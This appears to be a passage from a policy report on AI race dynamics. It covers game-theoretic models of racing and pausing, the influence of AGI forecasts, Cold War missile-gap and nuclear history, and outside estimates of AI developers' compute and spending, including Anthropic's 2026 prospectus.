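The formulas in the appendix to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, an unreviewed preprint, bear out only part of its argument that certainty encourages racing. Two states each choose to pause or to race. Here *C* is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1, and σ is technological uncertainty, the inverse of decisiveness. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, the formulas give these stable outcomes:

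| Cost of losing control, *C* | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both race | Both race or both pause |
| 3 | Both race or both pause | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

Where two outcomes are stable, which one occurs depends on whether the states trust each other. More uncertainty makes a pause easier in this case, because a state that gives up safety gains a less reliable advantage.

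Once the front-runner has a clear lead, the formulas no longer imply that certainty makes it race, because a leader that is sure of winning has less to gain by racing. If it leads by 0.3 and its rival races, it pauses at any value of *C* when σ is 0.1, but only if *C* is at least 0.15 when σ is 0.2. In a predictable race, the laggard is harder to stop than the leader. If the front-runner races, the laggard pauses only if *C* is at least 17.8 when σ is 0.1, compared with 4.2 when σ is 0.2. Pausing cuts the laggard's chance of winning from 4.7 to 1.1 per cent when σ is 0.1, a much larger proportional loss than the fall from 18 to 10 per cent when σ is 0.2.

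The preprint describes σ partly as doubt about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in its formulas one of the two states always wins, and σ determines only how much luck affects which one. A forecast that superintelligence will be possible within five years would therefore leave σ unchanged unless it also made clearer whose resources were sufficient. The model also has no dates, since the states choose only once.

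### Near and distant dates

In the earlier example of a three-month delay for testing, a forecast changes *p*, the chance of being overtaken. Suppose the testing is again worth 4 to the company, and a rival will take a prize worth 50 if the next capability comes within reach before the testing ends. If the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, the chance of its arriving during the test is 2.5 per cent and the expected loss is 1.25, so the company tests. If the forecast range is the next two years, the chance is 12.5 per cent and the expected loss is 6.25, so the company skips the test. If the range is ten to twelve years from now, which is just as narrow, the expected loss is zero and the company tests.

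This assumes that the company can make up the lost time later. If a three-month delay now still leaves it three months behind at the finish, a distant date gives less reassurance. Discounting still reduces the pressure to race a little, because a later prize is worth less today. At 10 per cent a year, a prize of 100 is worth about 75 today if it is three years away and about 15 if it is twenty.

Expected dates for AGI have moved closer while talk of a race has grown. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave AI a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They add that estimates have since fallen quickly and that many people now expect AGI within a decade. Over the same period, the idea of a race with China took hold in the United States, and in 2024 a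 commission that advises Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. This doesn't show that the forecasts caused the racing, because better AI models could have caused both. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, although anyone there can read the same forecasts. A near date may therefore lead to racing only when a government or company already believes the winner will dominate.

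### What everyone else has read

A developer learns something from a published forecast about both the capability and what its competitors now believe. If all developers read that AGI is three years away, each has reason to expect the others to speed up. The forecast can therefore have more influence than its accuracy justifies.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, show how rational people can give public information more weight than its precision alone justifies. In their model, each person wants their action to be close to both the true state of the world and what everyone else does. The weight they give to being close to others is *r*, which is between 0 and 1. Each person sees one public signal and one private signal. If the precision (one divided by the variance of the error) of the public signal is *a* and that of the private signal is *b*, people give the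 public signal a weight of *a*/(*a* + *b*(1 − *r*)). Anyone who cared only about the true state would give it *a*/(*a* + *b*). People give the public signal extra weight because they know that others have seen it, while they can only guess at others' private signals.

If the signals are equally precise and *r* is 0.5, the weight on the public signal rises from one half to two thirds. Suppose that a capability will arrive at the start of 2034, that developers' private evidence points to that date on average, and that a well-known forecast gives the start of 2029. Developers who weighed the evidence only by its accuracy would on average plan for the middle of 2031. Those who also wanted their plans to match one another's would on average plan for about September 2030. They might also put less effort into making their own estimates, since private evidence would count for less.

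Developers have private evidence that changes as their research goes on. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) models patent races with this feature. A laboratory with fresh results from its own training runs should know more about the next year than an outside forecaster does, so a poor public forecast could lead the laboratory to rely less on its own better evidence.

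Morris and Shin's paper became known as an argument against transparency, but Svensson (2005), in a reply also called *Social Value of Public Information*, disputed that reading. In Morris and Shin's model, more public information reduces welfare only if *r* is above one half and *b*/*a* exceeds 1/((2*r* − 1)(1 − *r*)). That expression is never less than 8, so private information must be more than eight times as precise as public information for this to happen. Svensson adds that when the two are equally precise, people are better off with the public signal than without it.

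But his defence does not settle the matter for AI. In Morris and Shin's model, people who all know the truth do what is best for society, whereas AI developers who all know the truth may still race, so even a perfectly accurate forecast could do harm. The model's result that people overweight public signals should still apply wherever one developer's hurry makes another hurry too. Angeletos and Pavan (2007), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, find in a wider class of models that this kind of mutual reinforcement makes people more sensitive to public information and their collective behaviour more volatile.

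By contrast, a developer may have less reason to pay for safety research when it expects others to do so, if everyone can use the results. Morris and Shin find that people overreact to private information when they want to act differently from one another. A published date might therefore have too much influence on how fast developers build and too little on how much they spend on shared safety research.

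How often a forecaster publishes also matters if readers overreact to noise. Morris and Shin mention that Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because errors in the monthly ones were making financial markets too volatile. A monthly revised date for AGI could have a similar effect on developers, and it would be much harder to check than a trade balance. (How accurate such forecasts have been is a separate question, which the section on measuring capability takes up.)

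### Safety work with a long lead time

Suppose a safety project costs 1 and takes two years. It is worth 3 if the dangerous capability arrives between years 2 and 6. If the capability arrives earlier, the project is not ready, and if it arrives later, the methods are out of date or somebody else has done the work. The developer funds the project if its expected benefit exceeds its cost.

| Forecast of arrival, every moment equally likely | Chance of arrival in years 2 to 6 | Expected benefit | Does the developer fund it? |
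|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20 years | 4/20 = 0.2 | 0.6 | No |
| 2 to 8 years | 4/6 = 0.67 | 2.0 | Yes |
| 0 to 2.5 years | 0.5/2.5 = 0.2 | 0.6 | No |

Narrowing the forecast range from twenty years to six makes the project worth funding, but narrowing it to a different range rules the project out again. A more precise forecast can therefore increase or eliminate safety spending, even when nobody is racing. Spending less on this project is not necessarily a mistake. If the capability is probably less than two years away, the money may do more good in something faster, such as tighter controls on who can use a model. The danger is that the developer cancels the slow project and funds nothing in its place.

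Waiting can look attractive here too. Suppose a developer with the 20-year forecast could start the project in any later year, as long as the capability had not yet arrived, and the useful period would still run from two to six years after the start. Seen from today, every start up to year 14 has the same 20 per cent chance of paying off. Later starts cost less on average, because the developer never pays for the project if the capability arrives first. The best plan is therefore to wait until year 14, for an expected gain of 0.3. But the project would then finish in year 16, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the capability will have arrived by then.

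The forecast has this much influence only because the funding decision is close. If the developer also counted benefits to the public, and these raised the value from 3 to 30, the expected benefit would be 6 under both the 0-to-20-year and the 0-to-2.5-year forecasts, and the project would be worth funding under either. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, a rough research note, likewise separates the probability of a scenario from the impact that a given strategy would have in it, which it calls leverage, and recommends multiplying the two. If a short timeline has a probability of 20 per cent and money does ten units of good there, while a long timeline has 80 per cent and money does two, the short one deserves priority by 2.0 to 1.6, so a funder who thinks an early date unlikely may still have good reason to prepare for it.

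### Whether to publish short timelines

People who work on AI safety disagree about whether to tell the public that they expect dangerous capabilities soon. The strongest objection is that investors who are convinced that AGI is near, but not that it is dangerous, would likely put money into AI companies and bring the date closer. Opponents of publication also worry more about revealing the reasoning behind a forecast than the date, because a detailed account of how to reach AGI might help a competitor, while "AGI may come within five years" is of little technical use. A bold forecast that turns out wrong could also make people less willing to listen to the next one.

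The strongest argument for publishing forecasts is that developers and governments cannot coordinate on a danger unless they all know about it and know that the others do too, which secrecy prevents. Keeping the reasoning behind a forecast secret also makes safety researchers less credible to other AI researchers, who see an alarming conclusion they cannot check. Some supporters add that publicity matters more when the forecast date is early, because governments would have time to notice a slower danger themselves.

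Supporters also argue that secrecy protects little because AI forecasts are so often wrong. If safety researchers are no better than other AI researchers at predicting how the technology will develop, a competitor who reads their forecast probably learns nothing useful. This is a good answer to the worry about giving away technical ideas but a poor one to the worry about racing, because a developer that believes an early date will hurry just as much if the date is wrong.

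The effect of publishing forecasts therefore depends largely on who already expects AGI soon. In 2021, opponents of publication could argue that most AI companies did not yet take seriously the idea that much larger models would lead to AGI, so spreading it might bring new competitors into the race. The largest technology companies have since invested heavily in data centres and chips, and the heads of the leading laboratories already think AGI may be close. Publication would now change the beliefs of governments, smaller investors and the public more than those of the leading laboratories.

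A forecaster could also publish the date and keep the detailed path private, or give both to a government in confidence. The government could use the confidential forecast to decide which safety projects to fund, but it would have to share the forecast to assure a rival government that both have seen the same evidence.

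## What happened when rivals' strength was hidden, exaggerated or revealed

Governments have sometimes learned a rival's true strength after years of guessing, and historians know how they responded. Emery-Xu and colleagues use several such cases to illustrate their model of technology races. They sort four of them by whether the gap between the rivals was large or small and whether it was public, and all four match the model's predictions. Because they chose the cases to illustrate the model, this agreement is not an independent test of it.

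### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That autumn it launched the first two artificial satellites, Sputnik I and II. These events prompted an intelligence estimate that the Soviet missile programme had an extremely high priority and might already be a crash effort. CIA (1975) traces the "missile gap" controversy to this estimate.

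Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". When his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles mattered less than whether the Americans believed in Soviet power, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. At a forum transcribed in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali used Soviet records to explain the bluff. In late 1959 Khrushchev chose to cut conventional forces, spend more on consumers, and rely on strategic missiles that would take years to develop. He feared that the United States would exploit his weakness in the meantime, so he hid it. Another historian, John Prados, added that a Soviet spy on the staff of the US Joint Chiefs could read the American estimates, so Khrushchev knew what the Americans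 believed.

The American forecasts were far too high until 1961.

| Date of estimate | Made by | Soviet ICBMs expected | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | CIA | 100 by 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Late 1957 | Air Force | 500 by 1960 | 2 at the end of 1960 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 36 by the end of 1960 | 2 |
| Early 1960 | CIA | 100 by mid-1961 | 4 during 1961 |
| September 1961 | All agencies jointly | 75–125 launchers by mid-1963 | 105–120 in October 1963 |
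| September 1961 | Air Force, dissenting | About 250 launchers by mid-1963 | 105–120 in October 1963 |

The last figure is itself an American estimate, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published.

Some of the error arose because readers misunderstood the forecasts. The Arms Control Association explains that until January 1960 the forecasts gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could deploy. Many readers took this for the number it would deploy. Early that year Senator Stuart Symington asked the director of the CIA, who had refused to discuss the latest estimate, to divide 36 by 12. Prados recalled that the next day's New York Times reported a Soviet lead of three to one. But 36 was a forecast for the end of the year, while 12 was the number of American Atlas missiles at the time.

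President Eisenhower had U-2 spy plane photographs that cast doubt on the missile gap. The National Park Service's *The Kennedy Administration and the First Minuteman Deployment* points out that he could not use them to answer his critics, because that would have shown the Soviets what American spying could do. The U-2 had also not covered the whole Soviet Union. According to Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, a satellite mission in late 1961 finally provided definitive proof that no missiles were hidden in the unexplored parts of Siberia.

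In September 1961, the agencies' joint estimate, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (Office of the Historian, 1961), lowered the figure for Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Air Force intelligence still estimated about 50. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* put the number of American ICBMs at 42 in the middle of that year. The usual comparison of about 40 American missiles to 4 Soviet ones therefore relies partly on hindsight. Prados noted that no American national estimate ever gave the figure of four.

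The United States was clearly ahead even on the figures of the time. It still built more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

### Why the American build-up went on

By the time new intelligence corrected the estimates of Soviet missile strength, much of the US build-up was already under way. In November 1961 the United States had 600 Minuteman missiles on order, and the Air Force wanted to add another 600 in the next budget. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, asked for 100. *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* reported that most of the president's advisers thought even McNamara's programme was larger than military needs could justify, particularly given the new intelligence. They wondered whether it would provoke a Soviet build-up that might not otherwise happen. They also expected trouble from a public that believed security required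 ever more missiles.

Carl Kaysen, who worked in the White House on the question of how many Minuteman missiles to build, described the debate in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. McNamara planned 1,000, but Kaysen and his colleagues thought 500 or 600 would be enough. One of their two main reasons was the lower estimate of Soviet forces. Kennedy sided with McNamara.

McNamara's plan helps explain why the correction moved him so little. His target list for 1967 allowed for 400 to 1,100 protected Soviet missile sites, each with one missile. Whether the Soviet Union had 10 launchers or 50 in 1961 made little difference to a range that wide. In a later interview held by the National Security Archive, he said that the planners did not know what the Soviet Union intended, so they asked what it could build in seven years. It built less than that, and the United States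 ended up with more than it needed. McNamara believed that this surplus stimulated a massive Soviet build-up. The journalist Fred Kaplan, who spoke at the same forum as Naftali, said that others think the build-up would have happened anyway.

Politics also influenced the decision. Kaysen cited Kennedy's campaigning on the missile gap and pressure from the Air Force, which still rejected the lower estimates. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara chose 1,000 because Congress would find it large enough, and that he could not have shown it was strategically necessary (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2011). Desmond Ball's history of the decision, *Politics and Force Levels* (UC Press, 1980), also examines bureaucratic bargaining and programmes inherited from Eisenhower.

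More information could have helped with only the planning problem, and only if it covered Soviet plans for 1967. Even a perfect count of the missiles in place in 1961 would not have revealed those plans. The missile gap is therefore strong evidence that accurate information about a rival's present strength is not enough to end a race. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if each side had been able to see, and believe, the other's plans.

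The correction may still have prevented a larger American missile buildup. The Air Force wanted 2,600 Minutemen by 1967. McNamara's main objection was that they would add little. In his middle scenario for that year, the force he proposed and the larger one the services wanted would each destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in the largest Soviet cities, but the larger one would cost about $10 billion more over five years. That argument was probably easier to win because satellite pictures showed no sign of a huge Soviet force. Naftali also said that once Washington stopped expecting a Soviet first strike, it worried more about subversion in poorer countries and put more effort into conventional forces and counter-insurgency.

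### What happened when the bluff was called

In October 1961 Kennedy sent the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, to tell an audience of businessmen how strong the American nuclear force was. Kennedy edited the speech line by line. According to Reeves, in *Missile Gaps and Other Broken Promises*, Kennedy was afraid that foreign governments might believe his own campaign claims about American weakness.

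The speech was accurate, and it showed the Soviet leadership that the United States now knew the Soviet Union was weaker. Naftali's account of what followed draws on Soviet leadership records that became available decades later. Khrushchev could no longer frighten the United States with imaginary missiles, so he decided to put pressure on it around the world rather than back off until his new missiles were ready. Naftali believes this led to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Khrushchev had other reasons for sending missiles to Cuba, including the defence of Fidel Castro's government, so the speech was not the only cause. Still, his response is close to what Stafford and colleagues' model predicts for a laggard that is still capable.

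Naftali found it odd that nobody in Washington seems to have suggested telling Khrushchev privately, even though the Kennedy brothers had a back channel to him. A private message would have given him the same facts without humiliating him in front of his allies. But it would not have reassured the American public, which had been hearing about the missile gap for years.

The new figures also made a first strike more tempting for the United States, which was ahead. During the Berlin crisis in the summer of 1961, Kaysen and a Pentagon official, Harry Rowen, drew up a back-of-the-envelope plan for a limited first strike on Soviet missile and bomber bases. Kaysen said one reason the plan seemed worth examining was that the United States had by then identified only a very small number of operational ICBM sites. He insisted that they never thought it a good idea to carry it out. But nobody could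 have planned such a strike on the back of an envelope while the Americans believed the Soviets had hundreds of missiles.

### Sputnik

Before October 1957 each superpower knew that the other had a satellite programme, but the Americans underestimated Soviet progress and Eisenhower did not prioritise speed. Emery-Xu and colleagues classify the launch of Sputnik I as a case where a rival publicly revealed a small gap. Eisenhower then gave new priority to the long-delayed Vanguard satellite project. An American launch failed in December, and the first American satellite reached orbit at the end of January 1958, less than four months after Sputnik.

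This is a clear example of a demonstration speeding up a competitor. It is weaker evidence for the model's actual prediction, that close rivals cut safety. The December rocket blew up on its launch pad, and haste may have contributed, but early rockets often blew up. The satellite that succeeded flew on an Army rocket that was already well advanced, so the response was quick partly because the government used a rocket it had previously held back.

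Sputnik also shows how a true disclosure can make a false claim more believable. Launching a satellite proved that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket, which made it easier to believe that it was building hundreds. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the space race as a case of public information and the ICBM race as a case of private information, although the same two governments ran both at once. The Americans had seen what Soviet engineers could build but had to guess how many missiles Soviet factories were producing. A competitor that watches an impressive demonstration of an AI model is in a similar position, because the demonstration does not reveal how many chips the developer has or what it will train next.

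### The atomic bomb

The scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany would get one first. Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Roosevelt about the danger in 1939. He told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. (Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as something he later wrote to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt had died in 1945.)

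Einstein's regret suggests that better information about Germany might have changed what he did, but it did not stop the American government from building the bomb. Late in 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos around then because the German threat had gone. Nearly everyone else carried on, and the first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the project had its own momentum, the war with Japan was still going on, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

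Forecasts of whether a bomb was feasible had a clearer effect than information about the rival. The amount of uranium-235 a bomb would need depended on the critical mass, the smallest amount of fissile material that can sustain a chain reaction. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that estimates in 1939 and 1940 ranged from one pound to 44 tons. A bomb was feasible at the low end if the right plant could be built, but not at the high end. American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission in open journals. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the Americans to forecast how long the uranium and plutonium bombs would take. By 1944 spending on the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had reached 0.4 per cent of US gross domestic product, and scientists had stopped publishing on fission.

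Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as rising decisiveness. That is plausible, but the United States also entered the war in December 1941, which would have brought more money and secrecy to almost any promising weapon. The optimistic estimate was also badly wrong, since a bare sphere of uranium-235 needs roughly 50 kilograms to reach critical mass, more than a hundred times the lowest guess. Inaccurate forecasts could therefore still start the spending, as long as they persuaded governments that a bomb could be ready before the war ended.

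The evidence on safety is mixed. Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged delay for more calculations and tests. The team checked and found the danger very improbable, though Teller and others kept worrying until after the Trinity test. A cautious critic could say that the team should have waited for more certainty.

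### Inspection by agreement

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty relies on inspections, whereas in the cases above one side learned about the other by spying on it or by watching what it chose to show. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, declare their nuclear material and let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the declarations. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the treaty holds partly because everyone can see how far ahead the nuclear powers are, so countries such as Argentina and Brazil have no reason to start a race they would lose.

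Argentina and Brazil were also competing with each other, and the gap between them was small. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil announced the same in 1987. Their presidents then visited each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency through which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. Such announcements should make both sides hurry in a highly decisive race between bitter enemies, but enmity had probably fallen before the inspections began, since elected governments had replaced military ones in both countries by 1985. Openness therefore helped two governments that already wanted to stop, but it probably wasn't the reason they wanted to.

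During the 1980s, Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections at its declared sites while running a secret nuclear weapons programme elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. The International Atomic Energy Agency has since sought wider access, because checking that a declaration is correct is much easier than checking that it is complete.

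South Africa refused nuclear inspections and secretly built six nuclear bombs between 1979 and 1990, then dismantled them. Emery-Xu and colleagues count this as a case where secrecy prevented a race, because no rival knew how far behind it was. They may be right, though it is hard to name a neighbour that could have raced. But refusing inspections made the United States suspicious, so it stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa.

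### Grain figures and export bans

The grain trade provides the closest economic parallel to the hopeful argument for publishing AI data. In 2007 and 2008 several governments restricted food exports because they feared running short, and importers rushed to buy. The price of rice roughly tripled within months, although the world had no serious shortage of rice. Each government was protecting itself against what it expected the others to do. In 2011 the G20, a group of large economies, responded by creating the Agricultural Market Information System, which publishes figures on supply, trade and stocks for wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, and runs a forum where officials can talk when prices jump.

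Its record is hard to judge, since there have been only a few price shocks and each had different causes. In 2012 a severe drought in the United States pushed maize prices to record levels, but countries did not respond with a wave of export bans as they had in 2008. Supporters can reasonably give the system some credit, though rice stocks were also more ample than in 2008. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many countries restricted food exports. India, which takes part in the system, banned most wheat exports that year and most exports of ordinary white rice in 2023. It did so to hold down prices at home, an aim that better figures on world stocks would not have changed.

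The figures themselves have had large gaps. China holds around half of the world's wheat stocks and does not publish how much it has. In 2018 it revised ten years of maize harvest figures upwards, and the US government's estimate of world maize stocks nearly doubled in a month, even though outsiders had been watching that market closely for years.

### Where AI is different

The American forecast of September 1961 proved accurate because missile sites took about two years to build, so analysts could photograph the foundations and estimate how many launchers would be ready by 1963. Large data centres also take a long time to build and are difficult to hide. Photographs don't show improvements in algorithms, however. Inspectors can check a declaration of uranium by weighing it, but they have no comparable way to check that a laboratory has declared all its ideas.

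McNamara also told Kennedy that the United States would find out about a larger Soviet programme early enough to respond, and that a new Minuteman would take about 26 months from order to deployment. An AI developer deciding whether to spend three months on testing, by contrast, may have only weeks to react to a rival's release, so even accurate figures could reach it too late.

The cases also provide little evidence about safety spending. In the missile race, the two sides competed over how many missiles they had, and both already knew how to build them. Building more missiles doesn't necessarily mean building each one carelessly. A missile can also deter an attack without being launched, whereas an AI company has to release its models or use them itself to earn anything from them, so it has a reason to hurry even when it knows that no rival is close.

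## How compute and investment are measured from outside

Outsiders cannot count the chips an AI developer uses, so they estimate the number from its spending, its suppliers' sales and the data centers where the chips run. Many public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute, which usually gives them in H100 equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing speed of one H100, an AI chip Nvidia has sold since late 2022.

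### Company accounts and capex forecasts

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft report their capex within about a month of the end of each quarter, sooner than almost any other official figure on AI. The reports measure spending reliably, though totals vary with what people count as capex. For the first nine months of 2026, Fitzgerald counts over $515 billion for the four companies. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), an article on a Turkish financial site, gives $496.7 billion, 93 per cent more than a year earlier.

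The companies also forecast their capex for the year and revise those forecasts as it goes on. In Fitzgerald's tally, the forecasts totalled at least $640 billion in January 2026 and $720–740 billion in October. Outside analysts can be wrong by a similar percentage over a single quarter. According to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, analysts overestimated Microsoft's third-quarter capex by 12 per cent, expecting $50.67 billion.

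Capex gives only an upper limit on the compute a company buys. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database puts the cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt (GW) of IT power, the electricity the computers can draw. Servers and networks account for $26 billion of that and construction for the rest. The $210 billion that the four companies spent in the third quarter would pay for about 5.5 GW if all of it went on AI data centres. But capex also pays for other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some of it goes on buildings that will have no chips in them for months.

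A bigger problem is that the company that uses the chips often doesn't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, so its cost shows up in the accounts of Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and others, mixed with everything else those companies build. Their capex figures therefore reveal very little about either lab. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) adds that institutional investors lend much of the money for Anthropic's expansion, with suppliers such as Google and Broadcom backing part of the risk. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's total.

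### What Anthropic's prospectus disclosed

Anthropic had to reveal much more when it prepared to sell shares to the public in November 2026. A company listing shares in the United States must file a prospectus, usually on a form called the S-1, and can be liable for false statements in it. Anthropic (2026) submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June. The public version appeared on 26 October with the total of the company's commitments left blank. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that an amendment on 2 November gave the total as $895.4 billion, excluding a further $150–175 billion in possible payments under deals with no fixed amount.

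Anthropic's commitments had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). About half, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026), and $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that pace, and Anthropic's customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Rivals can therefore now see that a long pause would be very expensive for Anthropic, whatever they did themselves.

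Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. Sean (2026) explains in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic can leave its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Either side can also cancel $34.9 billion of a contract with Lambda, a smaller cloud company, because Lambda did not lease a building in time. According to TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google*, neither side has given notice, and Anthropic says it does not currently intend to.

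The prospectus also gives some idea of how Anthropic uses its compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27 per cent of this went on serving paying customers, down from 44 per cent a year earlier, and that at least 66 per cent went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic does not divide that 66 per cent further. It also does not give its capacity in gigawatts or the share of each type of chip, so a competitor still has to guess how much computing the money buys.

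Developers sign contracts well before they receive the computing power. Anthropic, for example, says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months in advance. But a developer can also add compute quickly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, which outsiders learned only in November. They have no comparable document for OpenAI, which has filed a prospectus confidentially but does not plan to list its shares this year.

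### Chip sales

Chip makers' financial reports are a better guide to the world's total compute. Epoch AI splits the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter among chip types, using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides each type's revenue by an estimated price, as the *Methodology* for its chip-sales data explains. For 2024 it assumes an average price of $25,000–32,000 for an H100 or the similar H200, so $10 billion of revenue from these chips would mean 310,000–400,000 chips.

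The method works less well for companies that design chips for their own data centres. Google publishes no sales figures for its chips, so Epoch AI starts from revenue disclosures by Broadcom, which handles their production. In *AI Chip Sales* (2026), Epoch AI expresses the most confidence in its Nvidia figures and the least in its Amazon Trainium figures, which rely on indirect evidence.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (2026) puts global AI compute at more than 15 million H100 equivalents (H100e). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that figure to 8 January 2026 and says the chips need over 10 GW of power. Sales figures come out every quarter, and chips usually take another half a quarter to two quarters to begin operating.

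Working out who owns the chips requires further estimates. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership uses analysts' figures for each large customer's share of Nvidia's sales, adjusted slightly to fit the customers' capex. The capex and chip sales figures therefore share some errors, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent.

### Satellite images, permits and power connections

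Large data centres are hard to hide because their chips give off so much heat. Epoch AI looks in satellite images for cooling equipment outside the buildings, rows of backup generators and an electricity substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. It then uses the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much heat they can remove:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

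The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, have an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). The cooling water flow listed in a permit gives almost exactly the same figure.

Permits can also reveal the number and size of the diesel generators, because local authorities regulate their exhaust. Operators used to install enough generators to run the whole site, but many of the largest AI data centres now have fewer, so an estimate of a site's power based on the permit alone can be too low. Epoch AI used six sources, including the substations, gas turbines and cooling equipment, to estimate the power of each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

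Epoch AI believes that four out of five of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the actual value. Larger errors happen when it misidentifies the equipment. It once calculated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of that size, because it had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

Free satellite images also give early warning of new sites by showing when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Predicting the opening date is harder. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* notes that Epoch AI expected an Amazon campus in Indiana to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm, ranked the same campus fourth.

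According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database, the IT power of the largest single site has grown 2.3-fold a year since mid-2024, doubling every ten months. Its computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. As of 3 December 2026, the database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 per cent.

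Epoch AI (2025) released its maps for free, including satellite images it had paid for. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, SemiAnalysis has a similar model but sells it to companies. A frontier developer can easily afford this data, so the public and smaller governments probably learn more from free publication than OpenAI or Google do.

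### Press reports and leaks

Satellite images rarely show who is using a data centre, so estimates for individual developers rely on leaks and voluntary statements. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses two methods to estimate OpenAI's computing capacity. The first takes the capacity OpenAI has disclosed, which was 0.2 GW in December 2023, 0.6 GW in December 2024 and 1.9 GW in December 2025, and converts it to H100e using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. The second divides OpenAI's reported cloud spending by the hourly price of renting a chip. The two estimates are close for the end of 2025, at 1.74 million and 1.64 million H100e, but further apart for the end of 2024, at 384,000 and 506,000.

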